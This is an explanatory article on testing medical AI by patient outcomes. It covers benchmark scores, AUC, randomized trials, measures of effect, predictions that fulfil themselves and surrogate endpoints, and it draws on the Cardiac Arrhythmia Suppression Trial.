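# Testing medical AI by whether patients live: from knowledge scores to trials that count deaths

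## What medical AI does and how medicine tests a treatment

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from data and applies them to patient care, for example by estimating who is likely to die soon or by suggesting a diagnosis. Its developers mostly measure how often the output is right. To test a new drug, investigators give it to some patients and not to others, then compare what happens to the two groups. Finding out whether medical AI saves lives requires the same kind of test.

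### Two kinds of system

Predictive models use measurements of a patient to estimate a risk. The oldest are barely AI. An early warning score combines vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, into one number. *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* (Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues, 2016) notes that British hospitals have to use one. Newer models use messier data. CONCERN, an early warning system for hospital patients, works from nurses' record-keeping. A nurse who notices that a patient has turned pale or slightly confused tends to check on that patient more often and write more down. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system detects this pattern, estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours, and shows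 a green, yellow or red icon on the staff's patient list, updated every hour.

Other models work from the electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested one such model in Taiwan. It estimates a patient's risk of death and warns the physician when that risk is higher than that of 95% of a reference population. About one in ten emergency and ward patients exceeded that threshold, because people in hospital are sicker than the reference population.

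Large language models learn from a vast body of writing to produce text in reply to text. They can answer a patient's question about a rash or a doctor's question about a dose, and they can comment on a clinician's plan while there is still time to change it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool, AI Consult, at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. When an officer fills in a field such as the diagnosis and moves on, the record system sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a summary of the relevant guidelines and some sample replies. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow appears as a bell that the officer may ignore, and red opens a pop-up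 that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. One red alert helped a clinician spot and remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

An icon or a comment from one of these systems can affect a patient only if somebody acts on it. A trial therefore tests model-guided care, in which staff or patients receive the model's output and can act on it. The comparison is usual care, which patients receive without the output.

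### How developers score them

Developers usually test language models on knowledge benchmarks, which are fixed sets of medical questions or cases, and score the answers against a key, a rubric or expert opinion. An exam question might describe a 60-year-old woman with crushing chest pain and offer five next steps, one of them correct. A model that picks the correct option on 900 of 1,000 such questions scores 90%. A rubric suits free-text answers. For a parent's question about a feverish newborn, it might give five points for advice to seek care at once and two for asking the baby's exact age, and take away four for recommending aspirin. A reply with the urgent advice and the aspirin would then earn one point out of seven. Experts can also rate replies directly. Penda's quality team graded 100 replies from an early version of AI Consult on a scale from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding).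 It gave 64 of them a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not judge one because the visit was too thinly documented. All these scores depend on what experts believe. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* that this makes it hard even to recognise a model that is better than the experts.

Predictive models are simpler to check, because each patient either dies or survives. If 40 of 1,000 patients die within 90 days, and a model flagged 100 patients, including 28 of those who died, its sensitivity, the share of deaths it flagged, is 28/40 or 70%. Its specificity, the share of survivors it did not flag, is 888/960 or 92.5%. A lower threshold for flagging patients would catch more of the deaths but raise more false alarms, so developers also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC), which covers every threshold.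 The AUC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. If a model gave risks of 30% and 10% to two patients who died, and 20%, 5% and 2% to three survivors, it ranked five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.0.

Real ECG models come close to that example. In *Prognostic Value of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Electrocardiography for All-Cause Mortality*, Ahn, Jang and colleagues pooled published studies and got an AUC of 0.843 for death from any cause. The pooled AUC was 0.758 in external validation, where researchers test a model on patients from outside the data used to build it. The same model can also do better or worse on the same patients depending on when the ECG is taken. In *Prognostic Significance of AI-Enhanced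 ECG for Emergency Department Patients*, which covers 11,508 emergency visits, the AUC for death was 0.786 on the first ECG and 0.833 on a second one before discharge. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, needs more caution. Rossetti and colleagues report accuracy above 97% and an average AUC of 95% for CONCERN, but where only 40 patients in 1,000 die, a model that never flagged anyone would be 96% accurate.

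Most of these numbers come from old records. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* that no clinician saw the output at the time and no patient's care changed because of it. They searched five databases up to the end of May 2026 and found nine studies of AI tools that had gone live in adult internal medicine and that included a comparison.

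### From expert opinion to patient outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid recall two complaints about medical evidence from the 1990s. One was that doctors relied too much on the opinions of individual experts, and the movement for evidence-based medicine wanted them to rely on accumulated data instead. The other was that clinical trials had shifted towards surrogate endpoints, measures such as the concentration of a substance in the blood that stand in for what the patient cares about. Reformers pushed for trials to return to patient outcomes, meaning things that happen to patients and matter to them, such as death, disability, symptoms or time in hospital.

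Kaul and Khurshid think medical AI is now repeating both mistakes: relying on opinion and failing to test whether patients benefit. The first criticism applies more to language models than to an ECG model whose developers checked it against real deaths. The second applies to both, because correctly predicting a death does not by itself prevent it.

Investigators have regularly used random assignment in trials for more than 75 years, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025). CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist of what a trial report has to contain, and the paper explains its current edition.

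### The randomized controlled trial

In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides who gets the new treatment. If doctors could instead choose which patients to use a model on, they would probably pick the ones who worried them. More of those patients would die, and the model would look harmful. If better-staffed hospitals bought the software first, it would seem to save lives. Statisticians can correct for age or blood pressure, but not for a doctor's unease that nobody wrote down. Random assignment makes a patient's group independent of the patient's prospects, so unrecorded factors tend to balance along with recorded ones.

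Some imbalance remains, but it comes from chance, so investigators can use probability theory to calculate how big a difference chance alone would produce. Hopewell and colleagues say that simple randomization usually gives roughly comparable groups in trials of several hundred patients or more. Randomization depends on keeping the next assignment secret. If the doctor enrolling patients can guess it, the doctor may make a very sick patient wait for a preferred assignment.

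Before the trial begins, the investigators name a primary endpoint (or primary outcome), the result that matters most and the one they use to set the size of the trial. Lin and colleagues chose all-cause mortality at 90 days, the share of patients who die of any cause within that time. All other outcomes are secondary endpoints. Rossetti and colleagues had two primary endpoints, death in hospital and length of stay, and their secondary ones included cardiac arrest, sepsis and unplanned transfer to intensive care. Choosing the primary endpoint in advance helps protect against mistaking a chance result for an effect of the treatment. If a treatment does nothing, and investigators test it on twenty unrelated outcomes with a 5% risk of a false positive on each, they have a 64% chance of at least one false positive. They may then be tempted to present it as the main result. Hopewell and colleagues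 cite evidence that the outcomes in published papers often differ from those the investigators registered, frequently in favour of significant results.

Some patients in a trial do not get the care they were randomly assigned. A doctor in the model-guided arm may ignore the alerts, or a patient may move to a ward without them. An intention-to-treat analysis still counts every patient in the group to which they were assigned. Suppose that doctors ignore alerts mostly on the busiest nights, when patients do worse anyway. An analyst who dropped the patients whose alerts were ignored would remove deaths from the model-guided arm alone, and the model would seem to save lives even if it did not. Keeping them in also tells a hospital manager what happens to patients if the hospital installs the software and doctors ignore some of its alerts.

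Investigators do not always use the term strictly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial of AI Consult, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) use it for an analysis that excludes 306 patients whom clinicians from both arms had seen. The exclusion is defensible because those patients do not belong cleanly to either arm, but any exclusion departs from the definition that Hopewell and colleagues use.

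### Five ways to state one result

Suppose investigators randomize 2,000 hospital patients, half to each arm, and follow them all for 90 days. Under usual care 40 of 1,000 die, and under model-guided care 34 do. These figures are invented but close to the death rates of 4.3% and 3.6% in the Taiwanese trial.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk difference | 3.4% − 4.0% | −0.6 percentage points (6 fewer deaths per 1,000) |
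| Relative risk | 3.4% ÷ 4.0% | 0.85 |
| Odds ratio | (34 ÷ 966) ÷ (40 ÷ 960) | 0.845 |
| Hazard ratio | ln 0.966 ÷ ln 0.960 | 0.847 |
| Number needed to treat | 1 ÷ 0.006 | 167 |

The three ratios are nearly equal here only because death is rare. Odds compare the patients who died with those who lived, 40 to 960, while risk compares them with all patients, 40 to 1,000. If 400 and 340 patients had died, the relative risk would still be 0.85, but the odds ratio would be 0.77, and a reader who mistook it for a relative risk would overestimate the benefit by about half.

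A hazard is the rate of dying at a given moment among those still alive, and a hazard ratio compares that rate between the arms. Investigators normally estimate the ratio from the date of each death, so it reflects when people died as well as how many. The calculation in the table can use totals alone because it assumes the ratio stayed the same for all 90 days.

"A 15% lower risk of death" and "six fewer deaths per 1,000 patients" describe the same result, but the percentage sounds far more impressive. Doctors and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure, so Hopewell and colleagues want every report to give both. The absolute figure depends on the patients' risk of dying without the treatment. Among healthier patients, of whom 4 in 1,000 would otherwise die, the same relative risk of 0.85 would mean 0.6 fewer deaths per 1,000, and the number needed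 to treat would rise from 167 to about 1,667.

The number needed to treat also depends on which outcome is counted. Korom and colleagues found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with AI Consult, about the same relative change as in the invented trial. The number needed to treat was 18, meaning 18 visits per error avoided, not 18 patients per life saved. It was this low because errors were common; the two figures together imply an error in roughly a third of visits without the tool.

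Each of these results also needs a confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data. Investigators usually give a 95% interval, calculated so that it would contain the true effect in 95 of 100 similar studies. For the invented trial, it runs from about 23 fewer deaths per 1,000 to about 11 more. Because that range includes zero, statisticians would call the result "not statistically significant". The result is compatible with either a large benefit or a modest harm, so it does not show that the model makes no difference, although people often read it that way. In Taiwan, the hazard ratio for death was 0.83 with an interval from 0.70 to 0.99, which only just excludes 1, the value for no difference. If the invented trial had 10,000 patients in each arm instead of 1,000 and the same death rates, its interval would shrink to between 11 fewer deaths per 1,000 and 1 fewer.

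## Why a correct answer is not yet a life saved

Several things have to happen before a model's output prevents a death. The patient must have a treatable problem that the clinician is about to miss, and the model has to catch it. Somebody then has to see the output and act on it, and the action has to change the course of the disease. If any of these things doesn't happen, the patient does no better than under usual care, even if the model's answer was correct.

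### The chain in numbers

Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients, of whom 400 die under usual care. Clinicians miss a treatable condition in 500 of the 10,000. A model flags 90% of those 500, or 450 patients. Staff act on 60% of the flags, so 270 patients get a treatment they would otherwise have missed. The treatment saves 1 in 20 of them, or 13.5 lives, and mortality falls from 4.0% to just under 3.9%.

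| Scenario | Flagged | Treated | Lives saved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 450 | 270 | 13.5 | |
| Model flags 99% | 495 | 297 | 14.9 | 1.4 |
| Staff act on 90% of flags | 450 | 405 | 20.3 | 6.8 |
| Model flags all, staff act on all | 500 | 500 | 25 | 11.5 |

Better detection would add little because the model already caught nine in ten. Staff ignored four flags in ten, so getting them to respond would help much more. Even a perfect model with perfectly responsive staff would save only 25 of the 400 patients, because the other 375 would die whatever the model showed.

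Developers normally measure sensitivity in everyone with the condition, including patients whose clinicians had already spotted it, so a reported 90% probably doesn't mean that the model flags 90% of missed cases. If 2,000 patients have the condition and clinicians find 1,500 of them unaided, a model that flags 95% of those 1,500 and 75% of the 500 missed cases has an overall sensitivity of 90%. Flagging the cases clinicians had already found saves no lives, so the model saves about 11 lives instead of the 13.5 it would save if it flagged 90% of the missed cases.

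False alarms further reduce the number of lives saved. To catch 99% of cases instead of 90%, the developer might lower the threshold for flagging, and false alarms among the 8,000 patients without the condition might rise from 5% to 10%, which is 400 more. If staff act on 60% of these, 240 more people get a treatment they do not need. If the treatment kills 1 in 150 of them, it causes 1.6 deaths, more than the better detection prevents.

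### Exam scores

Most benchmark scores relate to only one number in this calculation, the 90%, and only indirectly. MedQA, the best-known knowledge benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, got 96% of them right, according to *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a review of 39 medical benchmarks. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the older question sets as mostly saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the top that the results hardly distinguish them. The 61 models in its comparison averaged 78% on MedQA, but many of them are small. The same models averaged 24% on MedXpertQA, a harder test of specialist reasoning. The strongest models tested, such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, are about a year old, so today's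 best scores are probably higher.

The review of 39 benchmarks contrasts scores of 84–90% on knowledge tests with 45–69% on tests that imitate practice, and concludes that exam success does not translate into clinical competence. The conclusion may well be right, but these scores are weak evidence for it, because the tests are scored differently and a harder exam would also have produced lower scores. The 60% on HealthBench, for instance, is a share of rubric points, while the 46% on DiagnosisArena comes from a set of difficult diagnostic cases.

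A more informative test is whether a model that gets an exam question right also gets the matching patient right. This tests the exam's construct validity, the degree to which it captures the ability it claims to measure. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on MedQA. For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten patient notes from a large academic medical center in which the physician had recorded the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 scored 71% on the exam and 28% on the patients. It scored 29% on patients who matched questions it had answered correctly, so its success on a question barely predicted its success on the matching patients. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, scored lower than GPT-4 on the exam (54%) but higher on the patients (48%).

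Some of that drop has ordinary explanations. The notes came without answer options, GPT-4 often gave no answer, and two patients who need the same drug may have little else in common. "Correct" also meant agreeing with the physician's note, whether or not the patient got better. Both models are now old. But few people who publish benchmark scores run such a check. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found widespread gaps in construct validity outside medicine too.

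Among human doctors, higher exam scores are associated with lower patient mortality. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which runs the certification exam for US internists, reported this in *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), based on a study of half a million hospital stays and nearly 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors. High scorers' patients died less often, but doctors' ratings from their training showed no such link. In a later study that ABIM publicized, patients of doctors in the top quarter on its continuing assessment had 8% lower seven-day mortality than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. ABIM has an obvious interest in these findings, but they still count against a claim by Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and co-author of the MedQA experiment. She said in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are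 they being tested properly?* that multiple-choice questions do not indicate how even real doctors perform.

I would not expect the link to carry over to models, though.

A doctor who studies hard enough to excel in an exam may also read charts carefully and follow up on test results, and those habits may keep patients alive. A model can excel in the same exam without having those habits. The doctors also treated the patients themselves, so they did not need anyone else to act on their knowledge.

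### Doctors with and without the model

Written cases are closer to practice than exam questions because the doctor or model has to produce a diagnosis or a plan. Some studies compare doctors alone, doctors with a model, and the model alone, which gives a rough idea of how much of the model's ability carries over to the doctor's decision. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, lists the main results.

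In *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians six diagnostic cases, with or without GPT-4. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians five cases about what to do next. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), McDuff and colleagues tested 20 physicians and a version of Google's PaLM 2 on difficult published cases, 302 in all, and counted how often the right diagnosis appeared in a list of ten.

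| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with model | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh 2024, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh 2025, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff 2025, diagnosis | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

The last column divides the doctors' gain by what they would have gained from copying the model. In the 2024 trial, the model outscored the doctors by 18 points, but the doctors who could use it improved by two, a gain that chance could explain. In the 2025 trial, doctors gained nearly as much as they would have by copying the model. Each trial used five or six cases, so the difference between the two results may be due as much to the cases as to the doctors.

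Newer models have a larger lead. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2026), Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. It scored 97% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for physicians, and 89% on management, against 34%. Its lead was smaller on 76 real emergency cases, where it gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases and physicians did so in 55.3%. On tasks like these, then, the model's knowledge is no longer the obvious weak point. The study could not test the later steps, because o1 worked alone and nobody treated a patient on its advice.

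### When the public asks

People without medical training seem to make much less use of a model's medical knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being a patient in one of ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

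When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, and the two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

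In the transcripts, the models named a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, often because users had not told them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, users began with only part of the necessary information, and they added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Users then failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and only 39% of the conditions on users' final lists were correct. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

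Neither of the usual inexpensive tests would have predicted this result. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, the models scored above 80% on the questions, but users succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

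The participants were volunteers paid £2.25 to work from a script. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than the script contained, and has more reason to mention it. The models date from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking for missing details. The choice between staying home and calling an ambulance bears much more directly on a patient's outcome than naming the disease does, and the chatbots neither helped nor hurt that choice. Trained clinicians treating real patients, as in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, may lose less of a model's accuracy when they use it.

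### What expert graders can establish

Experts who read a model's answers can spot a wrong dose, a missed emergency or an explanation that no patient would understand. Kaul and Khurshid accept that people are the ultimate judges of qualities such as empathy. But experts often disagree. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians graded AI tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care. They gave the same score on a six-point scale 48.7% of the time, but only 25% of the time when grading diagnostic accuracy. Their scores were usually within a point of each other.

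Panels can also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. OpenEvidence, a specialized tool for doctors, came out ahead of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all five qualities they rated. For accuracy, its wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points. Vishwanath and colleagues had earlier found general models ahead of OpenEvidence, using 12 graders from one institution who scored each answer separately.

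In each study, the questions came from users of the kind of product that won: OpenEvidence's own users in one, and users of a workplace version of ChatGPT in the other. OpenEvidence also sent out the survey for Feng and colleagues, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed it. OpenEvidence still led on questions from HealthBench, but by less (14 points for accuracy). Judging from the two studies, I think expert preference depends heavily on who asks the questions, who grades the answers and how they grade them.

 

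HealthBench raises a further problem because a language model grades the answers. OpenAI released this benchmark in 2025 with 5,000 health conversations and physician-written criteria for a good answer. GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion. OpenAI compared its judgements with those of clinicians and concluded that it had reached "clinician-level agreement". Kaul and Khurshid looked at the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors.

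| GPT-4.1: free of errors? | Both clinicians yes | Clinicians disagree | Both clinicians no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| No | 221 | 208 | 205 |

GPT-4.1 agreed with a clinician 78.5% of the time, and the two clinicians agreed with each other 75.4% of the time, so OpenAI's claim holds by simple percentages. But the table is consistent with GPT-4.1 being either less or more accurate than the clinicians. If all three were right whenever they agreed, and GPT-4.1 was wrong in every other case, then it was right in 3,380 of the 5,105 cases (66%) and the clinicians' judgements were right about 88% of the time. If GPT-4.1 was always right, the clinicians' judgements were right 78.5% of the time.

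Neither extreme is likely, and the figure could be even lower than 66%, since all three could be wrong together. Looking up the answer would settle many questions of fact, such as the usual dose of a drug. It is harder to know which of two treatments would help a particular patient more. Even long experience is a poor guide, because a doctor sees how patients fare on the treatment they got but never how they would have fared on the other.

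Graders may also fall back on official guidance. In HealthBench Professional, a later version for clinicians' questions, Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts and decisions directly to a guideline or similar document. Doctors follow guidelines only about 55–60% of the time, sometimes departing from them out of ignorance and sometimes out of good judgement about an unusual patient. One published case concerned an 87-year-old woman with heart failure whose heart drug, diltiazem, was making her legs swell. The furosemide she took for the swelling worsened her lack of potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and cut the furosemide, with good results. OpenEvidence, following the guidelines, recommended more furosemide and two additional drugs. Nobody knows how she would have done on that plan, but a grader using the guidelines could easily have approved it.

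Clinical evaluations of language models very rarely use real patient outcomes. Kaul and Khurshid examined a systematic review of 4,609 such evaluations, 789 of which concerned treatment. In 702 of those 789, the correct answers came from guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable benchmarks about treatment that drew on real patients' outcomes. Among other remedies, Kaul and Khurshid propose testing whether models can predict the results of completed trials.

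### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are cheap, fast and repeatable. Warner and colleagues ran 61 models through their suite, and anyone can test the next model on the same questions. No hospital could run a separate trial for each of those 61 models. Alaa and colleagues criticize MedQA but expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models, since most researchers have no health system in which to try one out.

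A bad score is also more informative than a good one. If a model catches only 10% of the 500 missed cases in the invented hospital, it can save at most 2.5 lives even if staff act on every flag, so investigators can skip the trial. If it catches 99%, it might save anywhere from zero to nearly 25 lives.

Safety tests can rule models out in the same way. Wu and colleagues built one called NOHARM from 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had consulted specialists. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, recommendations from the 31 models tested carried a potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Safety scores correlated only moderately with scores on other benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by its exam results could miss the danger. Specialists estimated the harm that would follow from the advice, but their judgment seems a good enough reason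 to keep the worst models away from patients.

### When an accurate prediction costs lives

Scores are least informative about the last step in the chain, which is whether the action helps. Kaul and Khurshid give the example of cancer screening. Randomized trials showed that screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer was less worthwhile than doctors had expected. Software that finds more polyps during a colonoscopy may also help less than expected, because some polyps grow too slowly to matter in the patient's lifetime and the procedure can perforate the bowel.

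Even an accurate prediction can lead to more deaths. Suppose 1,000 patients have severe pneumonia and all of them get intensive care. A model with an AUC of 0.80 marks 200 as high-risk, of whom 100 die, and 800 as low-risk, of whom 40 die. The hospital then shows the model's output to doctors treating a similar group of patients. The doctors conclude that intensive care is futile for the high-risk patients and withhold it, and 160 of the 200 die. At another hospital with the same kind of patients, doctors respond to the same output by giving the high-risk group extra attention, and 40 of the 200 die.

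| Response to the prediction | High-risk deaths (of 200) | Low-risk deaths (of 800) | All deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 140 | 0.80 |
| Doctors withhold intensive care | 160 | 40 | 200 | 0.88 |
| Doctors give extra attention | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0.66 |

Withholding care kills 60 more people and raises the AUC, because more of the patients the model marked as high-risk die. Extra attention saves 60 people but lowers the AUC. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) mathematically describes the first pattern, in which using the model harms a group of patients and their deaths make its predictions look correct.

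A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk of death die. Kaul and Khurshid call calibration the key property for using predictions safely. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because patients' risks have stayed the same. If the model had led doctors to save some of the high-risk patients, its old predictions for that group would now be too high.

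A hospital that watched only the model's accuracy would therefore be pleased when doctors withheld care and worried when they gave more of it.

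## When another measure can stand in for death

A model's accuracy can rise while more patients die, so accuracy cannot replace a count of deaths. Most patients survive under either kind of care, so a trial that counts deaths has to be large, which gives investigators a practical reason to look for other measures that may do better than accuracy. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20–78% of trials use a surrogate endpoint as their primary outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

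### Surrogates and their neighbours

Investigators use a surrogate endpoint in place of a patient outcome because they expect an intervention's effect on the surrogate to predict its effect on the outcome. Blood pressure often stands in for strokes, and tumour shrinkage for survival. Three other kinds of measure are easy to mistake for surrogates. The examples below concern sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

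| Measure | Example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Process measure | Antibiotics within an hour | The care that staff gave |
| Risk marker | The patient's age | Who is more likely to die |
| Surrogate endpoint | Fall in blood lactate | A change that should predict the effect on deaths |
| Composite outcome | Death or transfer to intensive care | Whether any of several events happened |

Age predicts death well, but no treatment changes a patient's age. Treatment can lower lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen, but lactate is a good surrogate for death only if treatments that lower it also prevent a predictable number of deaths.

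A composite outcome that combines deaths with other events can hide the effect on deaths. Suppose that under usual care 40 of 1,000 patients die and another 60 go to intensive care, while under model-guided care 40 die and another 40 go to intensive care. The composite falls by 20%, from 100 to 80, but the number of deaths is unchanged. The composite can also rise while deaths fall, because an alert may save lives by sending more patients to intensive care. Manyara and colleagues therefore want investigators to report the effect on every component when a composite includes a surrogate.

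### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate for death if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects deaths. Let Z be the treatment group, S the patient's surrogate measurements so far, and λ(t) the hazard of death at time t. In slightly simplified notation, Prentice's conditions are:

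- λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S). Among patients with the same surrogate measurements, the death rate is the same in both groups.
- λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t). The surrogate predicts death.
- E[λ(t | S) | Z] ≠ E[λ(t | S)]. The treatment's effect on the surrogate changes the average risk of death (E means average), so that better values in some patients do not exactly cancel worse values in others.

The first condition is the hardest to meet because it requires the treatment's whole effect on deaths to pass through the surrogate, with no side effect or extra benefit that bypasses it. A measure can therefore be a valid surrogate for one treatment but not for another. In Prentice's lung cancer example, smoking histories might be an adequate surrogate for comparing two educational programmes, which work by getting people to smoke less, but not for testing a preventive drug, which would have to work in some other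 way.

A measure that correlates with death in individual patients is not necessarily good enough to stand in for it. For example, patients often have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with many die more often. In an invented trial, a drug reduces the number of patients with many extra beats from 800 in 1,000 to 200 in 1,000.

| Group | Deaths, many extra beats | Deaths, few extra beats | All deaths |
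|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 40 of 800 (5%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 44 |
| Drug, if it acts only through the beats | 10 of 200 (5%) | 16 of 800 (2%) | 26 |
| Drug, if it also poisons the heart | 18 of 200 (9%) | 48 of 800 (6%) | 66 |

In the last row, the drug suppresses the extra beats but adds four percentage points to everyone's risk of death, killing 22 people. Patients with many extra beats still die more often than patients with few, as they do on placebo, so the correlation looks just as strong.

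### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that extra beats from the heart's lower chambers were a risk marker after a heart attack, and several drugs could suppress them. Doctors had reason to hope that suppressing the beats would save lives, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it did. Its investigators admitted only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so the drugs had already succeeded on the surrogate measure. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo.

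NEJM Clinician's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on one of the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo, and causes unrelated to the heart killed 3 and 5. The investigators stopped both drugs early and could not explain how the drugs had caused the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should use neither drug for mild or symptomless extra beats after a heart attack.

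The two groups had similar rates of three non-fatal events: fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks. A trial that counted only these events would have made the drugs look harmless.

CAST is directly relevant to AI models that read electrocardiograms, because extra beats are an electrocardiogram finding. A model that predicts death with an AUC of 0.84 produces an excellent risk marker. But if a treatment lowered patients' risk scores, investigators would still have to check whether fewer patients died.

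### Comparing effects across trials

Manyara and colleagues want two kinds of evidence for a surrogate. The first is an individual-level association, which means that patients with worse values on the surrogate die more often. The second is a trial-level association, which means that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on deaths. To look for a trial-level association, researchers collect completed trials that measured the surrogate and deaths, plot each trial's two effects as a point, and fit a line. If the points lie close to the line, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial predicts the effect on deaths fairly well.

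Blood pressure passes this test for drugs. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger falls in blood pressure went with larger falls in strokes, heart failure and deaths. They add that this does not establish blood pressure as a valid surrogate for renal denervation, a procedure that lowers it by damaging nerves to the kidneys. The record is worse in cancer treatment, where a review they cite found that 52% of surrogates had a trial-level correlation with survival of 0.7 or less, and only 23% reached 0.85. Of 109 trials published in 2005 and 2006 with a surrogate as the primary outcome, only 37 had reports that discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

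The line itself can mislead. Long, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, simulated sets of ten screening trials with 20,000 people in each arm. In one simulation, screening had no effect on late-stage cancers or deaths, so the trials could not show whether one effect predicts the other. The usual analysis still found a statistically significant link in 94% of the sets. If chance puts more people with late-stage cancer in one arm, more people in that arm will also die, so the two estimated effects move together even though both true effects are zero.

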